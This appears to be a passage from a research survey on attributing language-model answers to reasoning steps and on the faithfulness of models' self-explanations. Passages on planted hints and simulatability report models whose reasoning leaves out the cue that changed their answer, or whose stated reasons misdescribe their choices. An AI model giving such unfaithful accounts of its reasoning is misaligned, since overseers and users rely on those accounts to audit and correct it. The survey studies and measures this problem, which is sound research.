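AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, leaves the reasoning as the model wrote it. It divides the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer into units. In the main tests, the prompt units were sentences or lines, and the reasoning units were the blocks between blank lines, merged where necessary to leave at most 100. It then removes one unit at a time, runs the model on the remaining text, and records the average log-probability per token of each later unit. Averaging makes long and short units comparable.

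The program then fits a linear equation for each output unit $y_t$:

$$\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log p(y_t) \approx \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau) + \gamma_t$$

Here $|y_t|$ is the number of tokens in $y_t$, $I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if the program removed it, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. The coefficients are the scores. $\alpha_{s,t}$ is the influence of prompt unit $x_s$ on $y_t$, and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the influence of an earlier output unit $y_\tau$. For example, suppose removing the sentence about the hall's rows lowers the average log-probability of "12 × 30 = 360" from −0.2 to −2.2, and that of the next step, "so there are 360 seats", from −0.1 to −0.2. Removing the calculation lowers the next step to −1.6. The matrix of scores is then:

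| Removed unit | Effect on "12 × 30 = 360" | Effect on "so there are 360 seats" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt sentence about rows | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| "12 × 30 = 360" | – | 1.5 |

The main experiments remove each unit once, on its own, and put no penalty on the coefficients, so the equations have an exact solution in which every coefficient equals the leave-one-out score. The linear model can add information to these scores only when the program also removes several units together. A version that also removed random pairs took twice as many runs and improved results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 1%.

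Wei and colleagues tested four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. For each output unit, they removed up to 20% of the earlier units in order of rank, measured the fall in the unit's average log-probability, and reported the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. One baseline was their adaptation of the masking experiment in *Thought Anchors*, which they ran with and without taking the logarithm of the KL divergences. For the other, they numbered the units and asked a language model to list the ones that mattered most for a given step. They tried the model that wrote the reasoning, in two cases a related model without the extra reasoning training, and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model. The table gives the results on GSM8K, with the best variant of each baseline for each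 model.

| Method | DeepSeek-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Thought Anchors, masking | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking a language model | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |

The paper describes the gains on GSM8K as up to 15–30% over Thought Anchors and 70–165% over prompting. Against the best variants in the table, the gains are 3–19% and 41–131%, respectively. Across all five datasets, AttriCoT beat the masking method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset and nearly tied it in the other.

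Part of this lead is circular, because AttriCoT ranks units by the same fall in log-probability that the removal test measures. The masking method instead measures the change in the probabilities of all possible tokens, which can be large even if the probability of the token the model wrote doesn't change. The comparison also leaves out resampling, which measures something else.

Other studies have also found poor results for prompting. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out consequential steps from the text. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the data. Fine-tuning helped considerably for wrong answers but much less for right ones.

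Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, took correct solutions and removed steps for as long as the rest still led the model to the right answer. When Gemini-2.5-Pro chose which steps to remove, 31% to 43% of the steps remained, more than with a random order in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The random search had more steps to try removing, so the comparison is not exact. An order based on gradients left 18% to 31%, fewer than the random order in nine of the ten combinations. A small classifier trained on the model's activations identified the important steps at least 80% of the time, while Gemini did so at most 60% of the time. The labels for which steps were important came from the gradient-based search, so they reflected the model's internals to some extent.

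Integrated gradients can also score the steps of a finished trace. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, add up the token scores in each segment and train models only on the segments that seem important. They report more accurate and shorter answers.

### What each approach costs

An average solution in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Resampling each sentence 100 times would take 14,400 continuations, each covering half the solution on average, so the model would generate about 30 million tokens. AttriCoT scores every pair of units but needs only about one run per unit, or about 150 runs if its units were sentences. The model would read about 600,000 tokens and generate none, and software can process many of these runs at once.

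Macar and colleagues call computation the main limitation of resampling and consider resampling better suited to analyzing traces afterward than to monitoring a model in real time. In an experiment on job applications, they resampled only once from each sentence, but they used 500 traces for each version of a résumé and grouped similar sentences. For one résumé, sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate of "yes" decisions by 7.5 percentage points. This method measures the average effect of a kind of sentence, but not the effect of any individual sentence.

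### When the answers disagree

Suppose we remove "12 × 30 = 360" from the reasoning about the hall. The next step, "so there are 360 seats", becomes much less probable, so AttriCoT gives the calculation a high score. But if we let the model continue from just before the calculation, it will probably do the calculation again. If 98% of these continuations reach 360, compared with 99% of those that keep the calculation, the calculation's counterfactual importance is only about 0.004.

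A fixed-trace method can also underrate a sentence. In the binary digits case, the model proposes converting to decimal in sentence 13, writes "Let's try that approach to cross-verify" in sentence 14, and begins the conversion in sentence 15. Removing sentence 13 would probably make sentence 14 less likely. But sentence 15 restates the plan, so the rest of the solution would barely depend on sentence 13. The method would probably give sentence 13 a modest score, although resampling identified it as the turning point.

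Measures of a step's importance are also likely to disagree once the answer is settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models typically switch from temporary guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ends. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. Checks written after it do not change the answer, but each may still strongly affect the wording of the next.

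In some responses the answer is settled from the start, and continuations favour the correct answer at every step. For the smallest model Du and colleagues tested, this was true of 24% of responses with thinking mode off and 61% with it on. Resampling may find no important step in such a response, but AttriCoT will still show how its steps depend on each other.

Which result to use depends on the purpose. Someone checking how an error entered a particular solution needs the step's effect on the text that followed, while someone deciding whether to discourage a kind of step needs to know whether the model would reach the same answer without it. Macar and colleagues suggest saving computation by resampling only at selected positions. Fixed-trace scores could help choose those positions, but relying on them alone might miss a sentence like the one that proposed the conversion to decimal.

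## Asking the model which words mattered

Asking a model which words mattered takes one extra reply, whereas most other attribution methods need many runs of the model or access to its weights. Resampling a chain of reasoning can take millions of generated tokens. A user whose assistant has labelled a film review "negative" can ask "Which words led you to that?" even if the model returns only text. The reply can also point out that a compliment in the review was sarcastic, which a score for each word cannot express.

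Such a self-explanation has the same weakness as a generated citation, because nothing guarantees that it describes how the model reached its answer.

### Forms of self-explanation

Some forms of self-explanation are easier to check than others. The table shows four forms for the sentence "I hate waking up early", which the model has labelled as negative. The example comes from *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025).

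| Form | Possible reply | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Important words | "hate" | Hide the word and ask for the label again, which should change |
| Redacted text | "I [REDACTED] waking up early" | Ask for the label of the redacted sentence, which should change |
| Counterfactual edit | "I love waking up early" | Ask for the label of the new sentence, which should be positive |
| Written reasoning | "'Hate' expresses dislike, so the text is negative" | Plant a hint in the prompt and see whether the reasoning mentions it |

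A user can also ask the model to score every word, which makes the reply look like the output of an attribution method. The model can write any of these explanations before or after its answer. An explanation written first becomes part of the model's input when it writes the answer, so it can change the answer as well as explain it.

### ChatGPT's word scores against measured ones

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, had ChatGPT label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and score each word from −1 to 1. They compared these scores with those from LIME and from occlusion, which deleted one word at a time. They had no access to the model's probabilities, so their target score was the confidence, between 0 and 1, that ChatGPT wrote next to each label.

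| Order | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Labels changed by deleting the top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label first | ChatGPT's scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |
| Label first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Label first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| Scores first | ChatGPT's scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Scores first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Scores first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% |

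No method was clearly best, but the model produced its self-explanations along with the label, while LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences per explanation, which took about 20 minutes. Huang and colleagues concluded that self-explanations could replace LIME and require less computation.

However, the tests may have been too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones. One measure was the correlation between a word's score and the effect of deleting it. Occlusion should come first, because its scores are the effects of deletion, but every method scored between −0.03 and 0.02. Deleting one word barely changed ChatGPT's stated confidence, so many words tied and the program ordered them at random. The comparison also has no baseline of random scores, which would show how much any of the methods achieved.

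ChatGPT also gave many words the same score. The sentences averaged 18 words, but it used only about three different scores per sentence when it wrote the scores first and about six when it wrote the label first. When Huang and colleagues asked only for a short list of the most important words, LIME's top words scored higher than ChatGPT's list on comprehensiveness (0.17 against 0.10 with the explanation first, and 0.18 against 0.11 with the label first) and almost the same on sufficiency.

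Asking for an explanation also affected the labels. ChatGPT labeled 92% of sentences correctly when that was its only task, 88% when it scored the words afterwards and 85% when it scored them first. These gaps are only a few sentences out of 100, but they suggest that asking for an explanation slightly changes the behavior the user wanted explained.

### Self-consistency checks

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested explanations without using stated confidence. In one session, the model labelled a text and explained the label. The researchers then changed the text as the explanation implied and had the model label it again in a new session with no record of the first. The model could answer "unknown", so an explanation that listed important words passed if the model no longer gave its original label once those words were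 removed.

They ran these checks on five Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were labelling film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about short stories, and answering simple artificial questions about where a person is. They counted only texts that the model had labelled correctly.

Whether a model passed depended on the task and the form of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model gave reliable counterfactual edits only for film reviews, and reliable lists of important words only for the sentence pairs and the artificial questions. On film reviews, counterfactual edits worked best for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral and redaction for the 40-billion-parameter Falcon. Rewording the request made little difference to the large Llama 2 model. Madsen and colleagues concluded that users should not trust self-explanations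 in general.

An explanation can also pass the test while revealing little. In one case, a reviewer called a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and the worst in a long time, and the large Llama 2 model was asked to make the review positive with as few edits as possible. It wrote an almost entirely new review praising the film. The model then labelled this text as positive, so the explanation passed, but any glowing review would have passed too. The edit didn't show which words had made the original negative.

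These two studies established how to test a self-explanation, but they used models that are now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to current models.

### Whether the answer and the explanation draw on the same words

Admoni and colleagues use attribution scores to compare how much each word of a question contributed to a model's answer with how much it contributed to the model's explanation. If the explanation reflects the evidence the model relied on, the two sets of scores should rank the words similarly. The researchers collected over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

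In one example, the model picked "windy" as the answer to a question that mentioned sails. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.25 for its best explanation, that wind fills sails, and 0.08 for its worst, which focused on calm seas.

The average correlation was only 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME, depending on the model and questions, but 0.39 to 0.46 with integrated gradients. The gap between what drives an answer and what drives its explanation therefore depends heavily on the attribution method. The correlation was about the same for right and wrong answers, so a low value doesn't indicate a wrong answer.

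A more basic limit is that the measure detects which words made the explanation's wording probable, and these may differ from the words described as important in the explanation. For example, "I ignored the calm seas" could give "calm seas" a high score because it repeats those words, even though the sentence means they had no effect.

### Training models to explain themselves

Attribution scores can also serve as training data. For each question, Admoni and colleagues sampled five explanations and trained the model to prefer the one whose scores best matched the answer's scores over the one whose scores matched worst. On one dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model's average correlation with LIME rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and its accuracy changed by at most a point. Training on the best explanations alone lowered the correlation to 0.11.

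The gains mostly disappeared when a different attribution method computed the scores. Admoni and colleagues say this is because the methods measure different kinds of importance. They report that LIME and integrated gradients picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, which is how often two random picks from five explanations would agree. So it is hard to tell whether the training made explanations more faithful or just made them agree more with LIME.

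Doi and colleagues used a simpler target: the single word that, when hidden, most lowered the probability of the model's label. They found it by replacing each word of a text with "[REDACTED]" in turn. They then trained Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are based on Llama 2, to give that word when asked what mattered. They counted an explanation as faithful if hiding the given word changed the label.

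Their check on the training data compares asking the model which word mattered with measuring each word's effect by hiding it. On 1,000 social media posts, hiding the word that the 7-billion-parameter model named changed its label 12% of the time, and hiding the word with the largest measured effect changed it 34% of the time. For the larger model, the figures were 13% and 30%. Measuring has a built-in advantage here because the test also works by hiding words. But the task has only two labels, so the word with the largest effect is also the one most likely to flip the label, and 34% is probably close to the best that any single word could do. The smaller model evidently named a decisive word in only about a third of the cases where one existed.

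Training improved the scores in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and form of explanation. On lists of important words, the smaller model's score rose from 12% to 30% for the social media posts and from 20% to 46% for sentence pairs, but fell from 25% to 20% for news topics. Models trained to name important words also got better at redacting and editing text, which suggests that what they learned was not limited to one format.

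Training a model to explain itself sometimes lowered its accuracy. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop, but in their results one of the three kinds of training lowered accuracy on news topics from 75% to 53% for the smaller model and from 82% to 60% for the larger. Developers who use such training should therefore check the model's accuracy afterward.

### Planted hints in written reasoning

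Models that reason before they answer seem to explain their answers without being asked. To test whether the reasoning is complete, researchers ask a question with and without an added hint, such as "I think the answer is (A)". If the answer switches to A, the hint caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. For example, if the hint changes a model's answer on 30 of 100 questions and the reasoning mentions the hint on 12 of those 30, the reasoning discloses the hint 40% of the time.

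Turpin and colleagues used such cues in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), and the written reasoning often left them out. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. According to Doi and colleagues' review, reasoning models do better than ordinary ones but still have room to improve. In the earlier work on resampling, Macar and colleagues found that a hint's influence can build up gradually over many steps, which may be one reason it can escape notice.

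The test works only on models that follow the hint. If a newer model follows it on 2 questions out of 100, the disclosure rate is based on two cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem and argue that it makes hints unsuitable for testing the strongest models. They quote Anthropic's statement in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

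A hint test also checks whether the reasoning omits only one known cause. Reasoning that mentions the hint may still misdescribe everything else that influenced the answer, and the test gives no information about the many prompts that contain no planted hint.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that does not need the model to make a mistake. If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, a reader should be able to guess its answer for a similar but younger patient. They gave a second model the original question, the first model's answer and a similar question, and had it predict the first model's new answer, with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

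$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 33%.

The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. In each pair, the similar question was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids the unnatural text that deletion produces. Five models made the predictions, some of which were also among the 18. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with an average NSG between 11% and 37%. The explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

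The gains varied by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one group of pedestrians or another. In one dilemma, driving on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved. A perturbation method that replaced "men" with "women" would have exposed this inconsistency. Across the models, 5% to 15% of explanations were misleading enough that all five predictors got the next answer wrong.

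An explanation might help simply because it contains sensible reasoning about the subject. To test this, Mayne and colleagues swapped each explanation for one written by a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The models' own explanations did better in all five families:

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
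| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take this advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent, but a model with no such knowledge provided about nine tenths of the benefit. The rest could arise without a model observing its earlier computation, because a model that gives age a lot of weight when it judges a patient will probably do so again when it writes about that patient.

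People may benefit too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), another paper by Hong and Roth, reports that explanations helped human participants and language models predict a model's answers to new questions. Without an explanation, they tended to assume the model would repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, most of all when the original answer was wrong. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the new questions. Participants also became more confident, which helps only if the explanation is right.

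### Whether removal tests suit self-explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable*, the 2026 position paper, argues that removal tests are a bad way to judge self-explanations. It starts from three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified behind tests of faithfulness, and argues that language models violate all of them:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. But one model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt on different runs, so a single run proves little.
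- A model that treats similar inputs alike reasons about them alike. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so a changed answer need not mean that the removed text mattered.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. But a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still assign a sentiment to a review after every emotional word has gone.

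The paper adds that altered text can make a model refuse to answer.

Most of these problems apply equally to attribution scores, and researchers have ways to limit them. They can repeat a test many times, or score a fixed response so that sampling plays no part. They can also remove random text of the same length, as Yuan and colleagues did, to see how often removing any text changes the answer. The paper acknowledges that when a model ignores the input, the result can count as evidence against the explanation. For example, if a model calls a review negative with or without the word "boring", its explanation that it relied on "boring" is doubtful, unless another word in the review carries the same information.

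The objection is stronger for explanations in free prose. A list of important words expresses the same claim as a set of attribution scores, so it can be tested the same way, by deleting words. Deletion cannot test the claim that a reviewer's praise was ironic. That claim can be tested by using it to predict the model's answers to new questions, but the position paper does not discuss that kind of test.

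The paper instead proposes judging self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. A medical assistant could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and let the doctor weigh the arguments and decide. It hardly matters to the doctor whether those arguments describe the model's computation. But the paper also holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and an engineer investigating why a model failed or a regulator auditing its decisions still needs some test of faithfulness. The paper reports no experiments, so its proposal remains untested.

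### Asking compared with measuring

The table collects direct comparisons, including two from work described earlier. Higher is better in each row.

| Test | Model | Asking | Measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness of word scores on film reviews (Huang and colleagues) | ChatGPT, label first | 0.27 | 0.27 with LIME, 0.20 with occlusion |
| Labels changed by hiding one word of a post (Doi and colleagues) | Tulu-2 7B | 12% | 34% with leave-one-out |
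| Score gap between real words and random inserted ones (Horovicz and Goldshmidt) | Llama 3 | 0.019 | 0.033 with TokenSHAP |
| Effect of removing the top-ranked reasoning steps on school mathematics problems (Wei and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 72 | 167 with AttriCoT |

Asking the model which words mattered did as well as measuring their effect in only one of the four comparisons, which used ChatGPT on film reviews. The tests in that comparison could hardly distinguish any of the methods. Asking did worse in the other three. The tests by Doi and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues favour measuring, because both the tests and the measuring methods remove parts of the input. The TokenSHAP test avoids that problem, but the model's own scores barely beat random ones on it.

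Self-explanations look best at helping others predict a model's behaviour, but they have not been compared with attribution scores on this task. Mayne and colleagues did not test attribution scores. Hong and Roth's earlier test of MExGen measured how well attribution scores help a predictor, but it used smaller models and questions about passages of text, so its gains cannot be compared with those from self-explanations. A fair test would give the same predictor each kind of explanation for the same answers, and include explanations from an unrelated model as a control.

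Planted hints would also make a biased test. Researchers keep only the questions where adding the hint changed the answer, so removing it is bound to have a large effect, and a removal method will nearly always find the hint.

Users who can only exchange text with a model can still ask it which words mattered and then test its explanation. They can replace those words and ask the original question again in a new session. If the answer changes, but replacing other words of the same kind doesn't change it, the explanation has some support. If the answer stays the same, the model may have misreported its reasons, or the remaining text may have been enough to produce the same answer.
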